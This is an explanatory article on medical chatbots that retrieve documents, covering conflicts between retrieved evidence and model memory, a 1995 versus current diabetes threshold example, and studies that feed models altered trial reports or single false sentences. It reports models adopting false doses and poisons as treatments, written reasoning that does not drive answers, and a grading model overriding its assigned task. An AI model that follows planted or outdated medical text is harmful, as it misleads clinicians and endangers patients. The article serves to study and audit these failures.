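# Medical chatbots that retrieve documents: errors from conflicting or badly retrieved evidence, and how clinicians can audit for them

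## What is a retrieval-augmented medical chatbot, and what is a knowledge conflict?

A retrieval-augmented medical chatbot searches a collection of documents before it answers a question. A person types a medical question, search software finds passages that appear relevant, and a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes an answer from the question and the passages, usually with citations. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Kim, Sohn and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) that RAG is appealing in medicine because guidelines and drug information change often and clinicians want to see the evidence behind a recommendation.

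As of 2026, several kinds of product use this design. Literature assistants answer clinicians' questions from journal articles and guidelines. Consumer chatbots can search the web before answering questions about symptoms or medicines, and search engines show a written summary above their links. Some hospitals also have tools inside the patient record that draw on a patient's notes or local protocols. OpenAI claims that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a 2026 public-radio report. The company's figure covers all health questions, including those ChatGPT answers without searching.

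### How training stores knowledge, and why that knowledge dates

A language model acquires its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in passages of text. Training software compares each prediction with the real word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions, the model can complete a sentence about the glucose threshold for diabetes with a plausible figure. That figure is spread across parameters that also produce countless other facts, so no single entry in the model records it with its source and date. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state without being shown a document.

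A model's parameters stop changing when developers stop training it, but medical knowledge keeps changing. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), uses the term "temporal misalignment" for the resulting gap between what a model learned and what is now true. Kim and colleagues point to an evaluation of six leading models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, all of which did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. Newer models have later training dates, but their parameters still don't reflect guidelines revised after those dates.

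Xu and colleagues find a drawback in each of the three main ways to close the gap. Developers can edit individual facts inside the model, which may leave it inconsistent with itself. They can continue training it on new text, which takes a lot of computing and can erase things the model learned earlier. Or they can use RAG, which leaves the parameters alone and supplies newer text alongside the question. RAG is easy to update, since a hospital that revises a protocol only has to replace a file. But the old knowledge stays in the model, so Xu and colleagues consider conflicts between documents and parametric knowledge unavoidable in RAG systems.

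### The retrieval pipeline

Someone first chooses the corpus, the collection of documents the system may search. Kim and colleagues assembled theirs from sources common in medical RAG projects: PubMed (the US database of biomedical abstracts), Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls (an online medical reference). A hospital might add its own protocols. If a chatbot searches the open web, its corpus is whatever the search tool can reach, and no clinician has approved the individual documents.

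Whole guidelines are too long to compare with a short question, so software splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long. This can separate a recommendation from the title page that shows its date, or from the sentence that limits it to one group of patients. Unless the developers attach those details to every passage, the language model never receives them.

**Turning text into vectors.** A second, smaller model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. The system stores the passage vectors in a database and converts each new question into a vector in the same way.

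**Ranking by similarity.** The retriever, the component that does the searching, then scores every passage against the question. The usual score is cosine similarity, which for a question vector q and a passage vector p is

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors makes the score depend only on their directions. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. A high score means that the passage resembles the question in subject. It doesn't measure whether the passage is true or current, and the passage may not help answer the question. Kim and colleagues surveyed 29 medical RAG papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that the most common retriever was MedCPT, an open-source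 model specialized for biomedical text, which 28% of the papers used.

The system builds the prompt, which is the text the language model receives, from the question, some instructions and the k highest-scoring passages. The designer chooses k. Kim and colleagues set it to 16, partly to keep the work manageable for their expert annotators.

**Writing the answer.** The language model now produces its reply word by word. Both the pasted passages and the model's parameters influence each word, and there is no way to turn parametric knowledge off. In many systems the model also writes the citations as part of the same text. Annotators for Kim and colleagues therefore had to compare titles, source names and web addresses to work out which retrieved passage, if any, a given reference matched.

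Real products vary this scheme. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 studies of medical and nursing RAG and classed 36 as text-based systems roughly like the one above. Another 17 added a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities such as a drug and a disease. In six, which the review calls agentic, the model takes a more active part in the search. The review also includes a stage before retrieval, in which the system works out what the user is asking. An error there will misdirect the whole search.

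Chatbots that search the web use even more steps. According to *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a study of how retrieved arguments shift chatbots' stated opinions, such a system typically writes its own search queries, matches passages by their vectors, and then ranks them by topic, credibility and recency. The model often ends up with sources that disagree.

### One patient, two thresholds

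A clinician might ask a chatbot whether a patient has diabetes. The patient is an adult who is not pregnant and has no symptoms. Laboratory tests on two different days each gave a fasting plasma glucose of 132 mg/dL (7.3 mmol/L).

Under current criteria, the answer is yes. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (American Diabetes Association, 2025), a chapter of the association's 2026 standards, sets the threshold for fasting blood sugar at 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or more. The diagnosis requires two abnormal results unless the patient's high blood sugar is unmistakable on other grounds. Both results can come from the same test done at different times.

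Before June 1997, the fasting glucose criterion for diabetes was 140 mg/dL (7.8 mmol/L) or more on more than one occasion, according to Harris in *Classification, Diagnostic Criteria, and Screening for Diabetes*, a chapter of a 1995 handbook from the US National Institutes of Health. For patients below that level, she requires an oral glucose tolerance test. The patient drinks 75 grams of glucose, and a plasma level of 200 mg/dL or more two hours later indicates diabetes.

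Harris was reporting the consensus of her time, which was supported by long-term studies. These had suggested that diabetic damage to the small blood vessels was rare in people whose fasting glucose was under 140 mg/dL. An international expert committee later looked at the prevalence of retinopathy, the eye disease that diabetes causes. Mayfield relates in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus* (1998) that the risk in one large US survey rose steeply once fasting glucose passed about 109 to 116 mg/dL. The committee lowered the fasting threshold to 126 because that value corresponded best to the existing two-hour threshold of 200.

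*A clinical diabetes risk prediction model for prediabetic women*, a study of women who had previously had diabetes in pregnancy, used the 140 cutoff until June 23, 1997 and the 126 cutoff from the next day. Before the switch, seventeen women had two or more consecutive readings between 126 and 140, and all seventeen were diagnosed with diabetes within the three-year follow-up. The old cutoff delayed their diagnoses, although the result partly reflects the change in definition, since readings that were too low for a diagnosis in May would have qualified in July.

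The 1995 chapter is still on a US government website, where a search tool can find it. Its table of criteria has almost the same title as the table in the current standards, and the old table shows no year. A retriever that ranks by subject alone has little reason to prefer one to the other. If it returns only the old chapter and the language model follows the text, the chatbot's answer would run roughly like this (the wording is invented for illustration):

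> Two fasting glucose results of 132 mg/dL do not meet the fasting criterion for diabetes, which requires 140 mg/dL or more on more than one occasion. The patient should have an oral glucose tolerance test before anyone confirms or excludes the diagnosis. Source: National Institutes of Health, *Diabetes in America*, 2nd edition, chapter 2.

The chatbot's tone is measured and its citation is genuine, but the patient already meets the current criteria for diabetes, so the extra test is unnecessary. If the two-hour result were 180 mg/dL, for example, the old rules would classify the patient as having "impaired glucose tolerance" and leave the diabetes undiagnosed.

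### The three kinds of knowledge conflict

Xu and colleagues classify such contradictions by where the conflicting claims are found. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for systems that draw on several stores of information, still builds on their scheme.

A *context-memory conflict* is a contradiction between a retrieved passage and the model's parametric knowledge. ("Context" means everything in the prompt, including what the user typed.) The glucose example is very probably one, because the 126 threshold has been standard since 1997 and will appear many times in a current model's training data. The survey traces this kind of conflict to two causes. One is that the world has changed since training, so the document is more accurate than the model; *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, also names updated information as a common cause. The other is misinformation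 in the corpus or the conversation, in which case the document is less accurate.

The model should respond to those two causes in opposite ways. When the document is newer than the model, which is the case RAG is designed for, the model should follow the document. It should not follow the 1995 chapter, which nobody planted to deceive but which affects the answer as false information would. A contradiction alone does not show which case applies, so Xu and colleagues warn against methods that simply make a model favor its context or its memory. In practice, models sometimes follow one and sometimes the other.

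An *inter-context conflict* is a contradiction between two or more retrieved passages. One would arise if the retriever returned both the 1995 chapter and the current standards, because the prompt would then contain both 140 and 126. Misinformation can cause these conflicts, but a more common cause in medicine is that old and new versions of the same advice remain available together. Dates would resolve many of these conflicts if the passages still include them.

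An *intra-memory conflict* lies wholly inside the model, which gives different answers to different wordings of the same question. A model trained on both old and new textbooks might state 126 when a clinician asks for "the diagnostic threshold" and 140 when the question uses the older term "non-insulin-dependent diabetes". *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes these conflicts mainly to conflicting information in the training data, and reports only two notable earlier studies of them. Xu and colleagues add two further causes: randomness in how a model picks its next word, and the side effects of editing facts after training. Retrieval does not remove intra-memory conflicts. They also complicate the definition of the first kind of conflict, because a model whose answer varies with the wording has no single parametric belief for a document to contradict.

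Some retrieval errors involve no conflict. Harris also lists a fasting value of 105 mg/dL among the criteria for diabetes in pregnancy. A passage with that number doesn't contradict either threshold, because it concerns different patients, but a chatbot that applied it to this patient would give a wrong answer.

### Faithful answers and factual answers

Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and the retrieved text, while factuality is agreement with the best medical evidence. The chatbot's reply about the patient with 132 mg/dL is faithful, because everything in it matches the 1995 chapter, but it is not factual, because the criteria have changed. An answer can also be factual but not faithful, or it can be both or neither.

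| Retrieved text | Answer about the patient | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 chapter | Fasting criterion not met; do a glucose tolerance test | Yes | No |
| 1995 chapter | Diabetes, because both results are 126 or more | No | Yes |
| 1995 chapter | Diabetes ruled out, because both results are under 140 | No | No |
| Current standards | Diabetes, because both results are 126 or more | Yes | Yes |

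In the second row, the model ignored its source and gave the right answer from parametric knowledge, so a clinician who opens the citation will find a text that contradicts the advice. In the third row, a small slip makes the answer unfaithful. It treats a fasting result under 140 as proof that a patient doesn't have diabetes, which Harris never does.

The word "hallucination" blurs this distinction. *Conflicts in Texts* uses it for output that deviates from real-world facts or from the given input, so the answer in the first row is a hallucination by one test but not by the other. A vendor that advertises a low hallucination rate may have measured only agreement with the retrieved text, and a system could score perfectly on that measure while repeating a threshold from 1995.

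Faithfulness is also easier to check than factuality, since a reviewer needs only the answer and the passage, while checking factuality requires evidence from outside the system and someone able to judge it. Kim and colleagues assessed the use of evidence and the truth of the answers as separate stages. They reported how well their annotators agreed on each task, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.93 for matching a chatbot's references to the retrieved passages, which is only the first step in checking faithfulness, and 0.51 for judging whether the chatbot's individual statements were correct. The researchers attributed part of the variation in these judgments of correctness to differences in the clinicians' knowledge and experience.

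## How does a model choose between what it remembers and what it is shown?

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, with no separate step for weighing a document against its training. A context-memory conflict is therefore a difference between the probabilities of the possible answers when the prompt contains only the question and their probabilities when it also contains a retrieved passage.

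For the patient with two fasting glucose results of 132 mg/dL, a model without a document might give "126" a probability of 0.95 as the diagnostic threshold and "140" a probability of 0.02. With the 1995 chapter in the prompt, "126" might fall to 0.30 and "140" rise to 0.65, so a system that writes the most probable answer would write 140. (These figures are invented for illustration.) If the chapter had raised "140" only to 0.45 and lowered "126" only to 0.50, the chatbot would have written 126, and the clinician would not have seen how close the two probabilities were.

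Much of the research into where models choose between remembered and retrieved answers concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to the word the model is about to write. Earlier researchers assumed that some heads promote the remembered answer and others the answer in the document. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that highly influential heads contribute to both at once. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, measured the probabilities at each layer and found that the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network. Nobody has found a simple mechanism that selects between memory and document, so most of the evidence comes from experiments that change the document and record the model's answer.

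### ClashEval: false values of different sizes

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, current at the time, on 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, historical dates, Olympic records, names and places. Each model answered first from memory, without a document, and then with a relevant document that contained either the true value or a false one. The 249 dosage questions, all with answers in milligrams, came from UpToDate, a reference site that many clinicians use. One was about the maximum daily dose of extended-release oxybutynin for adults with overactive bladder.

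The researchers altered the true values by graded amounts. They multiplied each dosage by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, so a correct dose of 30 mg would become 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 45, 60, 90, 150 and 300 mg in the ten false documents. They moved dates by up to 100 years. They changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene in one version and Blob Lawnface in another.

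In the table, the first three columns of figures cover cases where the model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the opposite case.

| Model | Gave the document's false answer | Kept the correct memory answer | Gave neither | Gave the document's correct answer when memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
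| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |

GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one in about six cases out of ten. The last column matters just as much, because a model that ignored every document would score perfectly on a test with only false documents. Claude Opus accepted corrections as often as GPT-4o did but followed false documents about half as often, so a model can resist bad evidence better without ignoring more good evidence.

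A model's prior confidence was one of two things that predicted whether it would adopt the document's value. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer the model gave from memory. The more probable that answer, the less often the model followed the document. The slope ranged from −0.1 to −0.45 across subjects and models. At −0.45, a rise of 10 percentage points in the memory answer's probability went with a fall of 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document. Wu and colleagues also used these probabilities to choose between the two answers, which is one of several design changes meant to weigh the model's memory against the document.

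The other predictor was the size of the alteration, with models following a document less often the further its value was from their own answer. They were more likely to repeat the altered doses of 36 or 45 mg, which look ordinary, than the 300 mg dose, which a pharmacist would probably question anyway.

These percentages are averages over six subjects, so the rate for drug doses alone may differ from 61%. The researchers also warn that their dataset contains far more errors than real retrieval would. The main experiment supplied only one document at a time. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents, both models followed the false value less often, but their overall accuracy fell because more answers matched neither source.

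### Why earlier experiments seemed to disagree

Before ClashEval, two well-known studies seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, and the model still answered Germany. A model trained on a standard set of general-knowledge questions rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases, and gave the original answer in up to 20%. A second model, trained on questions about news stories, gave the original answer in up to 75%.

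Longpre and colleagues summarized such results with a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

The ratio leaves out every answer that matches neither the original nor the substitute. If 100 altered passages produced 20 original answers, 45 substitutes and 35 others, the ratio would be 20/65, or 0.31. A low ratio can also mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that a model may score low because it never learned the original answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found this in some of their smaller models, which almost never named a book's author when the prompt gave a different one, but couldn't name the author without the contradiction either.

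Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, asked eight models questions without giving them documents and had each model write out the background to its answers. ChatGPT then wrote a new passage as false evidence for a different answer. The researchers discarded cases in which either passage failed to support the answer it was written for, or in which a model changed its answer on seeing its own background text. When ChatGPT's passage was the only evidence provided, the models mostly followed it.

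Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by an independent researcher, puts the contrast at 47% of answers kept from memory in the 2021 study and 96% context-following in the 2023 study. The 47% is a summary across seven models, and it hides the wide range that Longpre and colleagues describe. According to the preprint, the studies only appear to disagree, because experiments on knowledge conflict have mixed up three situations:

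- **One document, no prior answer.** The model sees a document and a question. The quality of the document matters most.
- **Open competition.** The model has already stated its own answer, or the prompt contains evidence on both sides. The model's certainty matters most.
- **An instruction about sources.** The prompt says whether to use the document or the model's own knowledge, and this decides the matter.

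On this account, both older studies belong to the first situation but differ in how coherent their false passages were. A passage with a swapped name still contains traces of the original. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA but then mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

The account has good support, though Jeripity Venkata acknowledges not having tested the point about coherence. Xie and colleagues tested it by giving the same models both kinds of false passage. The models tended to keep their memory answers when the passage had swapped names, but gave them up when the passage was composed. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same direction of effect in all 31 of their models. Replacing a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) raised the probability of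 the false answer by a median of 0.19.

But coherence can't be the whole explanation. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also used incoherent passages with swapped names, yet its models almost always followed them. The memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. Those models were trained with many passages per question, while the models in the 2021 study were trained with one. A single retrieved passage often doesn't contain the answer, so a model trained that way probably learns to fall back on memory. The three-regime account attributes the difference to the volume of evidence overwhelming competition from memory. But it also classes the 2021 study as a case without such competition, so this part of the reconciliation is weak.

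Fouilhé and colleagues also found effects that coherence-based accounts would not predict. In one older model, placing 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the share in some newer models. Changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's use of memory by as much as 95 percentage points. A single percentage for "how often models follow documents" therefore reflects a particular combination of model, prompt and dataset, and is a poor guide to how another chatbot will behave.

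### Newer models and a single false sentence

Jeripity Venkata's own experiments give a more useful picture of recent models. They used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and put one false sentence, with no argument or source, before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These rates include many questions the models couldn't answer correctly in the first place, but Claude and GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.7% of the time on questions about the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia readers.

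Behavior changed when the model answered first and saw the false sentence in the next turn of the conversation. Claude then followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. The subject's popularity now mattered too, with GPT-5.5 following the false sentence in 94.6% of cases for obscure subjects and 71.0% for well-known ones. Gemini hardly changed. Fouilhé and colleagues urge caution in using popularity as a measure of resistance, because the link was clear in only 17 of their 31 models and absent in the largest.

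A standard RAG chatbot is closer to the first arrangement, since the passages arrive with the question, before the model has given an answer. But real systems usually retrieve several passages, and memory can then influence the answer again. Xie and colleagues found that when a prompt contained evidence for both the remembered answer and a conflicting one, models tended to choose the remembered one. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports the same bias and a tendency to choose whichever answer appears more often.

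### The task changes which source should win

Whether the model should follow the document depends on the request, though most of these experiments assume that it should. A clinician who asks for a summary of the 1995 chapter wants the obsolete figure of 140, but it would be an error to use that figure when the clinician asks whether the patient has diabetes.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) held the conflicting facts constant and changed the task. They counted an answer as "remembered" only if the model gave it consistently across several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. The tasks then required the model to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both views. The passages agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a plausible contradiction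 attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, and an absurd one attributed them to a dance party.

Conflict between the passage and a model's memory made little difference to copying. It lowered scores a lot in the memory-only task, even though the models were instructed to disregard the passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible. Memory also interfered when the task was to answer from the passage alone. Every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on the absurd passages.

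Jeripity Venkata found a much stronger effect of instructions. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini followed the false sentence in only 6% to 12% of cases, though Llama 4 Maverick still did so in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. The explicit warning may account for part of the gap between these results and the 33.7%. The false evidence also differed, since Jeripity Venkata used a single sentence with a randomly chosen name, while the plausible contradictions in *Task Matters* came from real passages supporting an answer that people actually hold. An outdated guideline is much more like those real passages, so a medical chatbot told to check documents against its own knowledge may still follow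 outdated ones in more than 6% of cases.

Sun and colleagues also found that conflict between memory and supplied text affects models that grade other models. They used GPT-4o to mark answers against a reference answer. In one case, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The passage recommended sandpaper and a few drops of motor oil, and the answer under review repeated this. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. That was good medical judgment, but its task was to check whether the answer matched the reference. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and a human was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between humans. An automated faithfulness score may therefore partly measure whether the grading model's own memory agrees with the text.

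### Why the final answer does not reveal its source

Only a conflict between a model's memory and a retrieved document can show which one the model used, and even then the result is ambiguous. If a chatbot retrieves the current diabetes standards and correctly answers that a patient has diabetes, the citation supports the answer, but the model would very likely have said the same without the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a retrieved passage that repeats the myth that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" when asked whether it does may have detected the error or ignored the passage. If the model answers "yes", it may have followed the passage against its memory, or its memory may contain the same myth. An accuracy score records only whether the answer was right, so it can't distinguish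 between these explanations.

Their remedy is a prompt that makes the model write the answer implied by the retrieved text, then the answer from its own knowledge, and then a comparison of the two. If they differ, the model has to identify the sentence responsible and judge whether it contradicts established science or history. The model gives its final answer after these steps.

The researchers tested this on 500 questions about common misconceptions, supplying only the misconception itself as retrieved text. The model answered 15.0% correctly with an ordinary RAG prompt and 62.0% with the step-by-step prompt. This was a deliberate worst case, and there was no comparison run without a document, so some of the 85% of failures could be errors the model would have made anyway. On a larger set of altered passages, the step-by-step prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 63.0% to 78.1%.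 With unaltered passages, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, because repeatedly prompting the model to doubt its documents also leads it to reject good ones.

There are two reasons to doubt the written comparison. First, the model states its "own" answer with the document already in the prompt, so the document may have influenced that answer too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and the simplest solution is to ask the question in a separate run with no document, as ClashEval does. Second, the model's explanation of how it settled the conflict may not be what produced its answer. The researchers inserted a line into that explanation saying that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the document. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, but the accuracy of three Claude models changed by only −3% to +7% in relative terms, even though the step-by-step prompt had improved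 their scores. There is therefore no good evidence that the Claude models' written explanations produced their answers.

### What a rational reader would do

It helps to have a standard to compare the models against. Suppose a document and a model's memory give different answers. Let p be the chance that a document of this kind is right, and c the chance that memory is right on a question of this kind. Assume that the two are independent and that exactly one of the answers is correct. Then either the document is right and memory wrong, which has probability p(1 − c), or the reverse, which has probability (1 − p)c. The document deserves a degree of belief equal to its share of the total:

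belief in the document = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c]

For a document that is right nine times in ten (p = 0.9), the results are as follows.

| Chance that memory is right (c) | Document right, memory wrong | Memory right, document wrong | Belief the document deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.270 | 0.070 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.32 |

The better source to trust changes where p equals c. In the bottom row, a reader who always followed the document would be wrong in 68% of conflicts, even though the document is right 90% of the time overall, because a document that contradicts a very reliable memory is more likely than usual to be wrong. Always trusting memory is no safer, since it would give the wrong answer in 79% of conflicts in the top row, which are the cases where retrieval was supposed to help.

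The models in ClashEval correctly followed documents less when their prior confidence was higher, but they seem to have adjusted too little. As c rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the probability that the document is right falls by 47 points, while the steepest slope that Wu and colleagues measured would reduce how often a model follows the document by about 11 points. The comparison is rough, because the probability a model gives its own words is not the same as its chance of being right, and the altered documents in ClashEval were much less reliable than the nine in ten assumed here.

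The formula also assumes that exactly one answer is right and that the two sources are independent. Both answers may be wrong, which can easily happen when the answer is a number. Allowing for this changes the top row to 73% for the document, 19% for memory and 8% for neither. Both answers may also be right for different patients, as with the lower glucose value that applies in pregnancy. Independence is doubtful too, because a web page and a model's training data can both draw on the same old textbook.

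The values of p and c are also not fixed for a given document and model. The 1995 chapter was reliable when it appeared, but its p is close to zero as a guide to current criteria. p also depends on the content of the claim. A dose ten times the usual one is a reason to lower p, so the effect of alteration size in ClashEval is partly sensible. Memory may be very reliable on a threshold that has stood since 1997 and nearly useless on a drug approved after training ended.

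Finally, the chatbot's response should depend on the possible harm as well as on how likely the document is to be right. If a document is 79% likely to be right and gives a higher dose than the model remembers, there is still about a one in five chance that the higher dose is wrong. For a drug with a narrow safety margin, it is sensible to show the clinician both doses and have someone check them before anyone prescribes.

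## What happens to a medical answer when the retrieved evidence is false?

Most experiments on knowledge conflict use general-knowledge questions, where a wrong answer does no harm. Models might resist false evidence better in medicine, because their training data includes a great deal about common treatments and developers train them to be careful with dangerous substances. In 2026, three research teams tested this by giving models false medical evidence, ranging from whole trial reports to a single sentence.

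### Real trials with the treatment replaced

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called MedCounterFact from real clinical trials. They began with 203 questions already answered by Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of the trials on a topic. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and most come with one to three trial reports.

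The researchers then replaced the name of the treatment throughout the question and the reports, and left the patients, results and statistics unchanged. They made four versions of each question, each with a different kind of replacement: an invented word such as "blirbex", a real treatment for something else, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. This produced 809 items. Three toxic versions are missing because GPT-5-mini, which made the replacements, refused to write them.

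In one example, the original trial tested starting HIV treatment on the day of a positive home test. The altered report calls this intervention "ladder". Llama-3.1-8B answered that the ladder group did better, with 80% on treatment after 12 months against 72% in the comparison group.

Nine models answered the questions under four prompts:

- the question alone;
- the question with the trial reports;
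- the same, with an instruction to be sceptical and lean toward "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible;
- the same as the second, with an instruction to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer.

The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain". In a second format, the models answered in their own words, and another model assigned each answer one of the same four labels.

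Mo and colleagues measured how often the models answered "uncertain" and how often they matched the Cochrane verdict on the original trials, a rate they call evidence adherence. Without trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often and matched the verdict less often. With the altered reports, their answers were much the same as with the real ones. In one side analysis, adherence was between 40% and 60% for every kind of replacement, and 20% to 40% of answers were "uncertain". A model that accepts a report but misreads its results also fails to match the verdict, so an adherence rate of 50% doesn't mean that the models rejected half the false reports.

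The sceptical prompt led to more "uncertain" answers, but their share mostly stayed below 40%. Much of this increase also appeared in answers about the real trials. With this prompt, replacing a real treatment with a false one raised the "uncertain" rate by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Telling the model to act as a clinician made no difference. The researchers found no refusals in the 1,600 answers they checked.

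Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither did a model with extra medical training. Larger models did do better in a separate test of false medical claims, summarized in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted under 25%. The results may differ because knowledge helps a model judge whether a claim is true, but may matter less when the model is extracting results from a trial report.

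### How early the evidence takes effect

For some models, Mo and colleagues could calculate the probability of each of the four labels before the model wrote anything. In the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the probability was spread widely across the labels when the prompt contained only the question. Adding the reports concentrated it on one label and almost eliminated "uncertain". The effect was about the same for real treatments, invented words and poisons. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. In a version of OLMo trained to reason at length, the reports instead made "uncertain" somewhat more probable, though "higher" was still the most probable label.

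A case study of the word "toaster" suggests how this happens. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of each word, then applied it to every mention of "toaster" in an altered trial report. The classifier labeled the word an object at first, but after about six mentions it consistently labeled it a treatment. Scattering the word through random sentences from other trials did not have this effect, so the medical setting alone can't explain it. The case study covered only one word in one model, but it fits the other results, in which the model's ordinary knowledge has little influence once it has read the report.

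The models' written reasoning rarely contained an objection. One model's reasoning did question the article, on the grounds that cocaine would not be part of an HIV regimen. Another's included speculation that a "SIM card" might be some kind of flat, absorbable material, which allowed the model to continue with the question. For toxic substances, up to 80% of the outputs gave no indication that anything was odd.

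Some of these failures don't depend on false evidence. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini no trial reports and asked whether sarin, a nerve agent, improved patients' health more than written advice on managing their own condition. It answered that the two had the same effect and described improvements in both groups, although there was no study to describe. The model seems to have responded more to the familiar form of the question than to its content.

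### Is it wrong to follow the evidence?

Mo and colleagues acknowledge that people usually want a model to follow the evidence they supply. Like the invented words, the name of a drug approved after a model's training is unfamiliar, and a model that answered "uncertain" about every unfamiliar treatment would be useless for new drugs. The same problem would arise with an old drug that researchers have tried in a new disease.

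The models' answers are also easier to defend because the prompt asks what the studies show, and "higher" accurately summarizes a report in which the ladder group did better.

This defense is much weaker when the treatment is an object or a poison. A clinician summarizing a trial of mustard gas would point out that something was wrong with the report. A chatbot could do the same by giving the reported result and adding that the treatment is toxic and the text probably corrupt. Even the multiple-choice format required a written rationale, so the models could have included this warning, and they failed by omitting it, whichever label they chose.

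### One false sentence in an exam question

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this dispute, because its questions have a correct answer regardless of the added text. It uses 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical datasets, with a false sentence written by a language model to support each wrong option. The sentence may misstate a threshold, invent a contraindication, reverse a relationship, reinterpret a symptom or emphasize an irrelevant detail. It may have no stated source, or it may be attributed to the patient or to an authority such as a guideline. One example falsely claims that revised guidelines have reduced the minimum duration of mania to 5 days, which makes bipolar I disorder look like the right diagnosis.

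Eleven model configurations, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, answered each question on its own and then with one false sentence added. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and 51.5% of the answers that had been correct became wrong. Per 100 questions, the models lost roughly 37 correct answers and gained 3 or 4 on questions they had previously missed.

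Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on another try. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) measured this variation by repeatedly asking a small model a subset of the same questions without false text. When the model had first answered a question correctly, an average of 20.5% of its repeat answers were wrong, but only 5.2% were the specific wrong option that the false sentence supports. The more informative figure from MedMisBench is therefore the 45.4% of correct answers that moved to the supported option, which is far more than chance variation would produce.

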